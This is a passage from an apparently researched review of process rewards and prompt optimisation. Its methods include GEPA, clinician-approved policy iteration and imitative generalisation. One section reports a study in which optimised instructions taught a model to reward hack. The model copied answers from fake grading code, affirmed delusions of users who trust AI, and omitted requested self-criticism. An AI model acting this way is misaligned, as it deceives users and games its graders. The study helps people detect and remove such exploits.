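$R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the right format, $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a good final answer, and $R_{\text{reason}}$ rewards correct claims in the trace. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the correctness of those claims counts.

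The three embolism traces, scored without the format reward, show why the choice of reasoning reward matters. If $R_{\text{reason}}$ is the share of steps that a judge finds correct, model A earns 1, model B earns $0.75\lambda$ and model C earns $1 + \lambda$. Model C always scores highest, but model B's wrong diagnosis scores higher than model A's lucky one if $\lambda$ exceeds 1.33. If $R_{\text{reason}}$ is instead the share of the expert's reasons that the model matched, models A and C both earn 1 whatever the value of $\lambda$, so the reward does not distinguish the shortcut from the sound argument. If $\lambda$ is 1, model B also earns 1, and the three traces provide no learning signal for GRPO.

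Kim and colleagues reward correctness rather than resemblance to an expert. Their chess model first learns a fixed format from 10,000 artificial traces. In this format, the model lists details of three candidate moves, such as whether each move captures a piece, how the game might continue and the player's chance of winning. Each claim has a predictable place, so a program can extract it and check it against the rules of chess or the output of the chess engine Stockfish. Numerical claims earn full credit within a tolerance and less credit further away.

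Some claims are much harder to get right than others, so the method shifts weight towards the ones on which the model still does badly. If $\mu_k$ is the model's recent average score on claim type $k$, the weight is

$$w_k = \frac{\exp((1-\mu_k)/T)}{\sum_j \exp((1-\mu_j)/T)}$$

before an adjustment that keeps every weight above a minimum. $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With two claim types, average scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and $T = 0.5$, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69.

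The table compares models that learned only the format with models that learned the format and then received one of two kinds of reinforcement learning. "Consistent" means that the model recommends the move to which it gave the highest chance of winning.

| Model | Further training | Best move found | Error in stated chance of winning | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
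| Qwen3-8B | Final move only | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Move and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Final move only | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Move and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Rewarding the claims did not reduce accuracy. Without that reward, the second model recommended a move that contradicted its own analysis in more than two-thirds of positions. Qwen3-8B also began repeating candidate moves, and the average number of different moves it considered fell from 2.20 to 1.65.

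The method also worked on school mathematics with a much smaller model. With a reward for final answers only, accuracy was 76.0% and 65.8% of arithmetic steps were correct. With the combined reward, the figures were 76.3% and 90.5%. According to the paper's abstract, training on final answers made the arithmetic worse, but the paper's results show a slight improvement, from 63.8% to 65.8%. Agreement between the trace's conclusion and the final answer did get worse, falling from 82.1% to 62.1%. The combined reward raised it to 88.9%.

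*Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions about charts. It checks whether the model identified the chart type and correctly reconstructed the underlying data table. On unfamiliar charts, the reconstructed tables were more accurate than a fine-tuned model's by 0.06 on a measure of edit distance. A model auditor could also verify the reasoning more easily, which the study attributes mainly to an added reward for following the expected process.

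None of these measures establishes causal faithfulness. A chess model could choose its move first, then write win probabilities that make the move look best, and still count as consistent.

The method also needs a reliable source to check each claim against, and tasks that have one often have checkable answers too. It therefore helps little with Ought's thirty-year forecasts. In medicine, a program can compare a claim about a scan with the patient's record, and the guideline programs that Shen and colleagues built can check some recommendations. But a physician must still judge whether a swollen calf outweighs a clear X-ray in a particular patient.

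## How instructions are learned as text

Prompt optimisation leaves a model's weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for a text $z$ that improves the model's answers when it appears in the prompt:

$$\max_z \sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is a problem and $y$ is its correct answer. For diagnosis, $z$ might include the sentence "If the patient has had surgery in the past month, consider a blood clot before pneumonia."

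### Searching over sentences

In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) wrote that they knew of no earlier work that treated learning in general as a search over sentences. They argued that language favours useful categories. "Left of the circle" is easy to say, while "mean saturation of the first five pixels in the third column" is clumsy and rarely matters. A learner that has to describe its conclusion briefly is therefore less likely to mistake a coincidence in a few examples for a general pattern.

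Models in 2017 could not follow arbitrary instructions, so the researchers first trained a network, the interpreter, on thousands of small tasks with written descriptions, then froze its weights. Sentences, unlike weights, can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, so they used a second network to propose descriptions of each new task and kept the one that helped the interpreter fit the examples best.

In one test, the system saw four pictures that shared a feature, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and judged whether a fifth picture had it too. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for the best alternatives and 50% for guessing. On a text-editing task it scored 76%, compared with 62%. However, the descriptions it chose rarely matched the true ones, so a sentence can improve accuracy without correctly describing the task. For example, the system could often judge the fifth picture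 correctly after working out only that the feature involved a circle.

By 2022, large models could follow written instructions without a specially trained interpreter. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) showed InstructGPT five inputs with their outputs and had it guess the instruction. They then gave the model each guessed instruction without the examples and scored its outputs on new inputs. Over 24 simple tasks, the guessed instructions averaged 43.6 out of 100, compared with 66.4 for human-written ones. For forming plurals, one guess was "Add 's' to the end of each word", which works for "cat" but not for "child".

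Examples can also fit more than one instruction. If the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot", the instruction might be to list the words that contain a T or the words with three letters. If every available example fits both instructions, no score based on those examples can distinguish them.

### Adding a person's judgement of the text

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using people's background knowledge to settle such ties. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains the idea with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photos is standing on snow. A network trained on them might learn that white pixels in the lower half of a photo mean "husky", a rule that a person would find absurd, and then fail on huskies standing on grass.

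Imitative generalisation searches for the text that does best on two counts together:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

$P_H(z)$ is how probable a person finds the text $z$ before seeing the labelled photos $D$. $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is how probable the person finds the label $y$ for the photo $x$ if they assume the text is true. By Bayes' rule, $z^*$ is the text that the person should find most probable after seeing all the labelled photos.

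The table applies the formula to 20 photos, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Text | Prior | Probability given to each correct label | Log prior | Log-probability of 20 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. | 0.01 | 0.90 | −4.6 | −2.1 | −6.7 |
| A photo with a white lower half shows a husky. | 0.000001 | 0.99 | −13.8 | −0.2 | −14.0 |
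| A husky is a small dog with short legs. | 0.01 | 0.30 | −4.6 | −24.1 | −28.7 |

The first text scores higher overall even though the snow rule fits the photos better, and a person who uses the first text will recognise a husky on grass. But the prior counts only once, while every photo adds to the term for fit, so the snow rule would score higher with 97 or more photos of the same kind. The method therefore needs a sensible text that fits the data almost as well as the shortcut does, which here would be a more detailed description of huskies.

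People can't make all the judgements that the formula requires. A search that tried 1,000 texts on 10,000 photos would need 10 million judgements about labels, or nearly 28,000 hours at ten seconds each. The scheme therefore has people make a sample of the judgements and trains models on it to predict the rest. As the search moves to new texts, people have to judge some of those too, and developers have to retrain the models. Otherwise the models would be assessing texts unlike any in their training data. Barnes suggests asking people which of two texts is more plausible, because putting a probability on a single text is too hard.

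Once the search has found $z^*$, people use it to label a random sample of the new photos, and a model learns from their labels to label the rest. People therefore make the step from snow to grass by reading a description, and the model only imitates them on photos drawn from the same collection as its training examples. This controls the model's average error, but a random sample can still miss rare failures.

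The main unsolved problem is the length of the text. Barnes expects that writing down everything a vision model knows about images would take an extremely long text, and doubts that words can convey some kinds of knowledge efficiently. Nobody could read a text the size of a library, let alone judge how plausible it is. One proposal is to have AI assistants find the passages relevant to each question. Another is to have two models debate what the text implies, quoting short passages that a person can check. Both make the person depend on models for the parts nobody has read, and whether those models would be reliable is much the same question the scheme was meant to answer.

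Alternatively, $z$ could be a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The notes could also be wrong. A note that called a snow detector a husky detector would fit the labelled photos perfectly, and to catch the mistake a person would have to notice that ears and fur had no effect on the detector.

There is also no efficient way to search through long texts. Barnes describes imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* presents it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan.

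### Optimising the score alone

The prompt optimisers that developers use today are simpler. They leave out the person's prior, and a model, not a person, applies the text. A well-known example is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training problems into a feedback set and a selection set. Score a simple starting prompt on the selection set and put it in a pool.
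2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few problems from the feedback set.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the reasoning traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. Have it diagnose the failures and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few problems. If it scores higher than the old one, score it on the selection set and add it to the pool.
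5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The choice in step 2 keeps the search from getting stuck. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1 and 2, prompt B solves only problem 3, and prompt C solves only problem 1. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every problem and better on one. It then picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, because A is among the best on two problems and B on one. An optimiser that always revised the highest-scoring prompt would never build on B, the only prompt that solves problem 3. Across four tasks, GEPA's rule gained an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the highest-scoring prompt.

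One of the tasks is to write a second search query when the first search has answered only part of a question. The starting prompt was one sentence naming the inputs and the output. Under GEPA's version, the second query should target what is still missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

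Across six tasks, optimising prompts with GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, from 45.2 to 54.9. Training the weights with GRPO raised it to 48.9. GRPO did better on competition mathematics (38.0 against 32.0). GEPA used an average of about 3,900 attempts per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. The prompts optimised for Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0.

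A learned instruction can affect a model in ways that its meaning doesn't explain. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, searching for additions to a prompt that would lower the score without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt included statements that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition problems from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

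GEPA normally maximises a task score. If $\mu$ is the scoring rule and $m$ is whatever it needs, such as the correct answer, the objective is

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(\text{output}_\theta(x, z),\, m)\big]$$

Agrawal and colleagues note that human graders' explanations of their scores can be added to the feedback in step 3. Steps 4 and 5 still keep whichever prompt scores higher, so GEPA could read an expert's comments and end up with a prompt that ignores them. Where a developer stores what is learned and whether the developer rewards expert reasoning are separate choices:

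| What is rewarded | Stored in weights | Stored in text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Outcome supervision, as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GEPA with a task score |
| Matching an expert's steps | Fine-tuning on expert solutions; SRL | GEPA with reasoning recall as the score |

The last combination is hypothetical, and would have the same faults as reasoning recall itself.

### Clinicians who approve each revision

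Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Policies*, object that optimisers like GEPA select revisions by score alone, in a process that people can't easily follow or correct. They propose Policy Iteration with Human Feedback (PIHF), which organises the search around how experts investigate failures. A "policy" here means the written instructions for solving a task and the tools the model may use.

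An overlapping team first used PIHF to diagnose rare diseases, as Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*. The starting policy was a written version of how clinicians work through a case. Each round of revision had three steps:

1. GPT-5.4 followed the current policy on 50 development cases, using medical databases, without seeing the correct diagnoses.
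2. Claude Opus 4.6 read the traces, used a rubric written by experts to find the rule that had led the reasoning astray, and proposed a revision.
3. A clinical expert accepted the revision only if it was sound clinical reasoning, as opposed to a trick that suited the benchmark, and only if performance on the 50 cases did not get worse.

The team ran 42 rounds, and 17 of them changed the policy. The resulting policy has eight phases. The model forms a first impression, lists candidate genes, sorts them by the strength of the evidence, and builds a case for and against each disease. It then rates its confidence and searches again if its confidence is low. Before giving its final ranking, it compares the leading candidate with rarer diseases that fit the patient's features more specifically.

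This procedure rejects unsound revisions that raise the score, which GEPA would accept. It also rejects sound revisions that lower the score. But the clinicians judge whether a rule is sound in general, not whether the model's trace matches what an expert wrote about the same patient. The study also measured only diagnoses, so it does not show how closely the model's reasoning on a case resembles a clinician's.

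The system, liteOdyssey, ranked the correct disease first in 59.3% of 1,243 published cases, compared with 26.5% for GPT-5.4 without the policy or databases. For the 679 diseases absent from the development cases, the figures were 59.0% and 25.9%, so the policy is not just a list of remembered diagnoses. Other models could also use the policy. On the larger of the two benchmarks, the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 57.2%, close to GPT-5.4's 59.6%. On the other, it reached only 40.3%, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.4.

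The comparison with GPT-5.4 alone combines the effects of the instructions and the databases. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues separated these effects on three sets of cases, using a stricter test of whether the first-ranked disease was correct. The "newly described" cases involve diseases the team could not link to a standard catalogue, often because they are recent or poorly documented.

| What GPT-5.4 received | LIRICAL (370 cases) | Newly described (150) | Wider sample (573) |
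|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical features only | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| An automatically optimised prompt | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| The same prompt and the databases | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| The full policy | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

The paper says that the policy brought the largest gain. That holds for the first two sets, but not for the third and largest, where the databases added 38.6 points and the policy another 7.7. Across all three sets, the databases added about 27 points and the policy about 12. Some of the credit for the databases also belongs to PIHF, since the team chose them during development. But the full policy includes specialised tools, so the 12 points don't measure the effect of the written reasoning alone.

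The gains were much smaller on real patients whose diseases ordinary clinics had failed to diagnose. The team adapted the policy with 50 cases from the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network and tested it on 465 others, using GPT-5.3. With the policy, the model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 19.1% of the test cases, compared with 15.5% without it. Physicians who did not know which system had written each answer also rated the policy's diagnoses higher, at 3.15 compared with 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 5.

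### Expert procedure against score-driven search

In the later study, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues gave the same 50 development cases to GEPA and to ACE, an optimiser that collects lessons in a written "playbook". Both used GPT-5.4 and had access to the same sources of medical information. The table shows how often each system ranked the correct disease first.

| Policy | 50 development cases | 320 other LIRICAL cases | All 1,193 held-out cases |
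|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| GEPA | 62.0% | 46.2% | 42.3% |
| ACE | 68.0% | 49.1% | 40.8% |
| PIHF, with clinicians | 66.0% | 54.4% | 57.5% |

ACE did best on the development cases but worse than the clinicians' policy on everything else. The other LIRICAL cases were harder even for the model without a policy, whose score was 8.9 points lower on them than on the development cases. The score fell by 11.6 points with the clinicians' policy, 15.8 with GEPA and 18.9 with ACE. The larger falls for GEPA and ACE suggest that these two optimisers had fitted their instructions more closely to the development cases. However, there were only 50 development cases, so each one changes the score by two points.

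The texts support this reading, since both optimisers kept answers to particular development cases. One part of GEPA's policy links a specific combination of features to the diagnosis that had been marked correct. *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (2024) similarly reported that earlier optimisers sometimes copied examples word for word into instructions that should have been general. Nobody has tested whether removing the stored answers would make GEPA's policy work better on new cases.

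The comparison also can't show how much the clinicians' approval contributed, because their policy started from an expert workflow and came with specialised tools. The people who compared the systems had also developed one of them.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues then automated the clinicians' role in a version called PIHF-MCP, where a language model acts as an investigator with guidance based on the clinicians' feedback. When studying a failure, the investigator should keep several explanations open, choose a test that can distinguish between them, and predict the result before running it. For example, if a system that looks for evidence about a claim misses a document, it may never have retrieved the document, it may have lost the relevant fact in a summary, or a later query may not have used it. The investigator reads the intermediate results to see which of these happened before changing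 the instructions.

PIHF-MCP's formal objective is the expected task score, as in GEPA. Experts influence the search but not this objective, and the guidance contains no expert solutions to the problems. The table compares the two methods on finding all the documents relevant to a claim (HoVer) and on mathematics (LiveBench-Math). GPT-4.1 Mini carried out the tasks for both.

| Test | Method | Labelled examples | Attempts | Cost | Score |
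|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | GEPA | 450 | 7,051 | $34.09 | 51.7% |
| HoVer | PIHF-MCP | 95 | 259 | $8.49 | 59.9% |
| LiveBench-Math | GEPA | 242 | 1,839 | $4.36 | 64.1% |
| LiveBench-Math | PIHF-MCP | 48 | 96 | $3.50 | 63.8% |

GEPA's costs are estimates. PIHF-MCP needed far fewer attempts than GEPA, but part of its advantage may come from the model that revised the instructions. In a related test, that model was GPT-5.6-Sol, which is much stronger than GPT-4.1 Mini.

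The related test used hard reasoning problems, on which the starting instructions scored 25.4%. With the detailed guidance, GPT-5.6-Sol raised the score to 42.4%, and two other investigators reached 41.2% and 40.1%. When the researchers replaced the guidance with two generic sentences, GPT-5.6-Sol tried two revisions, neither of which helped, and stopped after 102 of its 600 permitted attempts. Detailed guidance therefore seems to matter more than the choice of investigator. The test doesn't show that the guidance had to come from clinicians, because nobody tried equally detailed guidance from another source.

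### Building instructions from people's explanations

A more direct way to use people's reasoning is to turn their explanations into instructions, as Li, Papay and Klinger (2026) do in *iPOE* for tasks in which people label short texts. In one example, a person wrote "I felt … when I had to do the dishes earlier", where the missing word was "bored" or similar, and explained, "I hate the repetitive nature of dishes. Ugh." A language model turned this into a general guideline to choose "boredom" when a text expresses a negative reaction to a repetitive or tedious task.

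The method collects one guideline for each explained example and starts with an empty list of instructions. In each of up to 500 rounds, it draws a few guidelines at random and tries adding them to the list, swapping them for existing ones or merging them with guidelines for the same label. It also tries removing guidelines and changing their order. It keeps a change only if the model's score on the training examples improves.

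The table shows macro-F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for recognising emotions and for checking health claims against evidence. The random guidelines came from human explanations.

| Task | Model | No guidelines | Random guidelines | Selected, from human explanations | Selected, from model explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Qwen3-4B | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Emotions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
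| Emotions | Qwen3-30B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Health claims | Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Health claims | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Health claims | Qwen3-30B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Guidelines based on human explanations helped little and sometimes did harm when the researchers picked them at random. Most of the improvement came from selecting them by score. Explanations that a language model wrote after seeing the correct label worked about as well as human ones. Human explanations did slightly better on health claims, but that test has only 75 claims.

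These results resemble Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people who had not read a job application could guess its effects as well as those who had. In both cases, an outsider's plausible explanation was as useful as one from the person who made the judgement. A developer who wants accuracy can therefore use models' explanations, which are cheap, but iPOE's gains are not evidence that the instructions captured how the annotators thought.

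Selection by score does not remove unsound guidelines either. One guideline in the learned prompt for detecting hate speech is to pay attention to apostrophes in unusual places. It may have helped on some training examples, or it may have been kept because the same paragraph contained a useful rule.

### Learning separate rules

A long prompt is hard to revise, because changing one sentence can affect how the model applies the others. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this with SPO4SOP, an algorithm that learns a set of rules that each work alone. Each rule consists of a label, a pattern that triggers it and any exceptions. One learned rule predicts that a cancer patient will return to hospital if the disease is still unstable or under intensive treatment at discharge, unless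 the patient is stable and no cancer treatment has begun.

The model checks each rule separately. If none applies, it gives a default label, and if rules for different labels apply, a fixed order of priority decides between them. The algorithm starts with no rules. When no rule applies to a case and the default label is wrong, a language model writes a new rule. When a rule gives the wrong label, the language model adds an exception.

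All the rules go into a pool $P$, from which the algorithm picks a small set $S$ to maximise

$$F(S) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{n}$$

where $F(S)$ is the macro-F1 score on $n$ validation cases and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each extra rule. Separate rules make this choice cheap. Twenty rules can form more than a million sets, but the model only has to apply each of the 20 rules once to each case. A program can then work out what any set would predict.

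SPO4SOP learns from correct labels without expert explanations, so its rules belong with GEPA's prompts in the table of four combinations. The results below are macro-F1 scores for judging whether a contract supports a statement, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper from its reviews, and predicting whether a patient will return to hospital. GPT-4.1 Mini applied the text in the first four rows. MIPROv2 is an older prompt optimiser.

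| Method | Contracts | Paper reviews | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without learned instructions | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.753 | 0.779 | 0.541 |
| GEPA | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.450 |
| SPO4SOP | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on labels | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 |

SPO4SOP matched or beat the other optimisers on all three tasks, although its lead was clear only on the one about hospital patients. Splitting the instructions into separate rules therefore did not reduce accuracy. Fine-tuning a much smaller model still did better on every task, but it had the advantage of using all the training examples. Zhou and colleagues ran SPO4SOP on only a small part of them because it needs so many calls to a language model. The rules also depend on a capable model. When Qwen3-4B applied them, scores on two of the three tasks fell below those for reasoning without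 instructions.

To close the gap, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini write reasoning traces with the rules in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the traces that reached the right label, then trained it further with a variant of GRPO. The final scores were 0.851, 0.825 and 0.652, level with or slightly better than fine-tuning on labels. But the finished model no longer has the rules in its prompt. What it learned is again stored in its weights, so editing a rule would not change its behaviour without retraining.

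## Whether learned instructions are easier to understand than weights

Prompt optimisation leaves a developer with a text that contains everything it changed. A person can read a 10-kilobyte set of instructions in under ten minutes. The weights of an 8-billion-weight model, at two bytes each, take up 1.6 million times as much space and consist only of numbers. But a short text can still be hard to understand, depending on what the reader needs from it. Four questions separate the possibilities:

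- Can a person make sense of the text?
- Can someone who has read it predict what the model will do in a new case?
- Can a reader find everything the model learned in it?
- Does editing a passage change the behaviour it describes, and nothing else?

Anyone can read the instruction "If the patient has had surgery in the past month, consider a blood clot before pneumonia." A physician would predict from it that the model considers a clot first for the man in the embolism case, who had a knee replacement ten days earlier. If the instruction also made the model overlook clots in patients who had not had surgery, the text would be incomplete, since it does not mention those patients. Researchers could test editing by changing "month" to "week" and checking whether the model stops putting a clot first for this man.

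Only the first question is about the text alone. With instructions $z$, the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$, and the weights $\theta$ are as hard to understand as before. The learned change in behaviour is the difference between this probability and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability without the instructions. The weights are the same in both, so the text must cause the whole difference, but a reader may not be able to see how.

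### Exploits written in plain English

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested this on three tasks with flawed rewards that a model could learn to exploit. They used GEPA to optimise instructions for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. For comparison, they used reinforcement learning to train the same model's weights on the same rewards.

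- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions. Half contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as fake grading code or a black square beside one option. The reward goes to the hinted answer if there is a hint and to the correct answer otherwise.
- **Targeted Sycophancy** has users ask about delusional ideas, for example that the new streetlights are watching them. Notes on earlier conversations show whether the user trusts AI blindly or checks what it says. The reward favours agreeing with trusting users and giving sceptical users a sensible reply.
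- **Word Chain** asks the model to link two words through common phrases and list reasons why each link might be invalid. A judge model reads the whole response, so admitting a weakness can lower the reward.

Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without writing any reasoning, because they expected instructions to reveal such exploits more clearly than reasoning traces do.

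The optimised instructions were often blunt. One set told the model to look for grading code in the question and choose the answer in that code "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy". With these instructions, the model gave the hinted answer to 98% of the hinted questions. In Targeted Sycophancy, the highest-scoring instructions told the model to sort users into believers and sceptics and never to debunk a believer's idea.

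A judge model examined cases in which the model had used an exploit and checked whether the text revealed it. The judge read either the optimised instructions or, for models trained with reinforcement learning, the reasoning trace. In Word Chain, among models that used the exploit often, the judge found the exploit in the instructions 93% of the time and in the traces 1% of the time.

The 93% comes from runs in which the researchers asked the model writing the instructions to look for exploits. The models they tried had seemed to avoid suggesting any. Without that request, only one Word Chain run learned to use the exploit often, and its instructions revealed the exploit 32% of the time. In Hinted MMLU, the request made almost no difference to how often the instructions revealed the exploit.

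The size of the gap in Targeted Sycophancy depends on the judge. GPT-5 found the exploit in 45% of the traces from the models trained with reinforcement learning that used it most. After rechecking a sample with Claude Opus 5, Biddulph and Carroll estimated that the figure could be about 75%, which is still below the figure for instructions. The two judges disagreed about 18.0% of the traces but only 4.2% of the instructions. In a trace, the model may note that the user says the answer is A and later choose A without giving a reason, while an instruction usually states the rule outright.

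Biddulph and Carroll also report how often the judge's verdict on a set of instructions matched the model's behaviour. Their figures imply the following counts.

| Task | Instructions with exploit rate above 20% | Of these, exploit stated | Instructions with exploit rate of 20% or less | Of these, exploit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 576 | 573 | 56 | 30 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 39 | 34 | 47 | 2 |
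| Word Chain | 60 | 29 | 39 | 2 |

In Word Chain, the judge found no statement of the exploit in about half of the instructions under which the exploit rate exceeded 20%. Some of these instructions may have taught the model nothing and left its existing overconfidence in place.

Someone who read only the 30 sets of instructions in the top row's last column would have wrongly expected the model to use the exploit. Most of these cases involved a hint in which the assistant seemed to have answered the question already. The instructions were to repeat that answer, but the user had asked the model not to anchor on its previous response, and the model often did what the user asked. In one test, the average reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87 when the researchers deleted that sentence from the user's message.

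### Deleting the exploit

A person can remove an exploit from learned instructions by deleting the text that causes it, whereas removing one from the weights requires further training. Editing the instructions also brings human judgement of the text back into the process, as in imitative generalisation. Biddulph and Carroll used Gemini 3 Pro in place of the person, giving it a description of the exploit and telling it to remove every passage that might cause that behaviour. In all three tasks, the model given the edited instructions used the exploit less and had a higher "true reward", a score for what the researchers actually wanted.

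The paper gives exact averages for Word Chain, where the exploit rate is the share of responses without frank self-criticism. The true reward is the average of a score for frank self-criticism and a score for the chain itself, judged without the model's comments.

| Instructions | Exploit rate | True reward | Implied score for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As optimised | 47.0% | 0.392 | 0.25 |
| Known exploit removed | 24.7% | 0.492 | 0.23 |
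| Anything that looked like an exploit removed | 43.4% | 0.412 | 0.26 |

Removing the known exploit roughly halved its rate and barely affected the chains, so the edit mostly did what a reader would expect. The last row is less encouraging because Gemini, given only a general definition of an exploit, left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". It did not know that every user had asked for a critique. So a person cleaning up instructions also needs to know what users will ask for. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

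One published example contains a second trick that the clean-up missed. Word Chain requires set phrases, whose meaning goes beyond that of the individual words. The instructions suggest linking nouns through words like "the", as in AIRCRAFT → THE → COMPLETION, and list ordinary phrases like "the car" as high-scoring. A person reading the instructions could see that this advice goes against the task. Gemini left it in because the description of the exploit covered only self-criticism. The true reward does not reliably catch the trick either, because it uses the same judge model to decide which phrases count.

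Some of the remaining wording still caused an exploit after cleaning had removed the exploit's description. Calling the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the answer from the grading code more often. Telling it to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. In these cases, cleaning reduced the exploit but did not eliminate it. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would probably notice such phrases. That seems likely for these two, although they are easier to spot when the reader already knows the exploit.

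Long instructions also contain sentences that have no effect, and a reader cannot tell which ones matter. To find out, the researchers divided the instructions into pieces and tested versions with different pieces removed. In every task, they could cut the text to less than half its length and keep at least 95% of the reward, and the shortened text still stated the exploit. The instructions about grading code shrank from 742 characters to 208, while their reward fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

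### What the text may leave out

In two of the three tasks, reinforcement learning achieved a higher reward than any set of instructions. The optimiser may have missed better instructions, or the strategy may be hard to put into words. Biddulph and Carroll tried to narrow the gap by giving the optimiser responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning. This raised the average reward in Word Chain by 0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding that model's reasoning traces didn't significantly improve results in any task. Optimised instructions can therefore describe part of what a model learns through reinforcement learning, but developers can't assume that they describe all of it.

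Instructions may also omit behaviour that the model already had. An early version of Word Chain called for a "ruthlessly critical eye" instead of a list of possible flaws. The model rarely criticised itself under any instructions, so the optimised ones did not have to discourage criticism. Even instructions that record everything the model learned can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour.

The study used only one model to carry out the instructions, and each exploit could be described in a sentence or two. Biddulph and Carroll expect a reasoning trace to reveal a complicated exploit, such as one in a long programming task, about as well as instructions do. Their results favour instructions mainly when the misbehaviour is simple enough for a model to carry out without writing down its reasoning.

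### A cheat sheet for 22 million problems

The exploits were easy to understand once someone had written them down. In a mathematics competition, a rule was just as easy to read, but people still had no explanation of why it worked.

The mathematicians Terence Tao and Damek Davis launched the contest with the SAIR Foundation in March 2026. It builds on a project that settled more than 22 million true-or-false problems in algebra, according to Tao's announcement on the blog What's new, *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026). Each problem is to determine whether one equation implies another, where both equations involve an operation $*$ that combines two things into a third.

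Suppose that $x = x * y$ for all $x$ and $y$. Setting $y$ equal to $x$ gives $x = x * x$, so the first equation implies the second. But it doesn't imply $x = y * x$, because if $a * b$ always equals $a$, the first equation holds while $y * x$ equals $y$ instead of $x$. Showing that an implication is true requires a proof, while one counterexample is enough to show that it is false.

Contestants wrote a cheat sheet of at most 10 kilobytes for inexpensive language models. Without one, such models were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Tao reported that with a suitable sheet they were right 55–60% of the time. He hoped the winning sheets would capture the most productive techniques for solving the problems.

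A participant named Heath submitted a sheet that is easy to follow but hard to justify. *Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) describes it as a decision tree with "no mathematical content". It uses five features of the first equation's form, such as how many variables it has and how deeply its brackets are nested. It was one of the more accurate public entries on one set of hard problems, with 80.0% correct, but it got only 59.0% on another set.

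A person can apply such a tree and predict its answers perfectly without learning any algebra. As Cázares describes it, the tree must sometimes be wrong, because it can answer "false" after looking only at the first equation, and every equation implies itself. Its success may come partly from how the organisers selected the problems, which would explain why its accuracy dropped on the other set.

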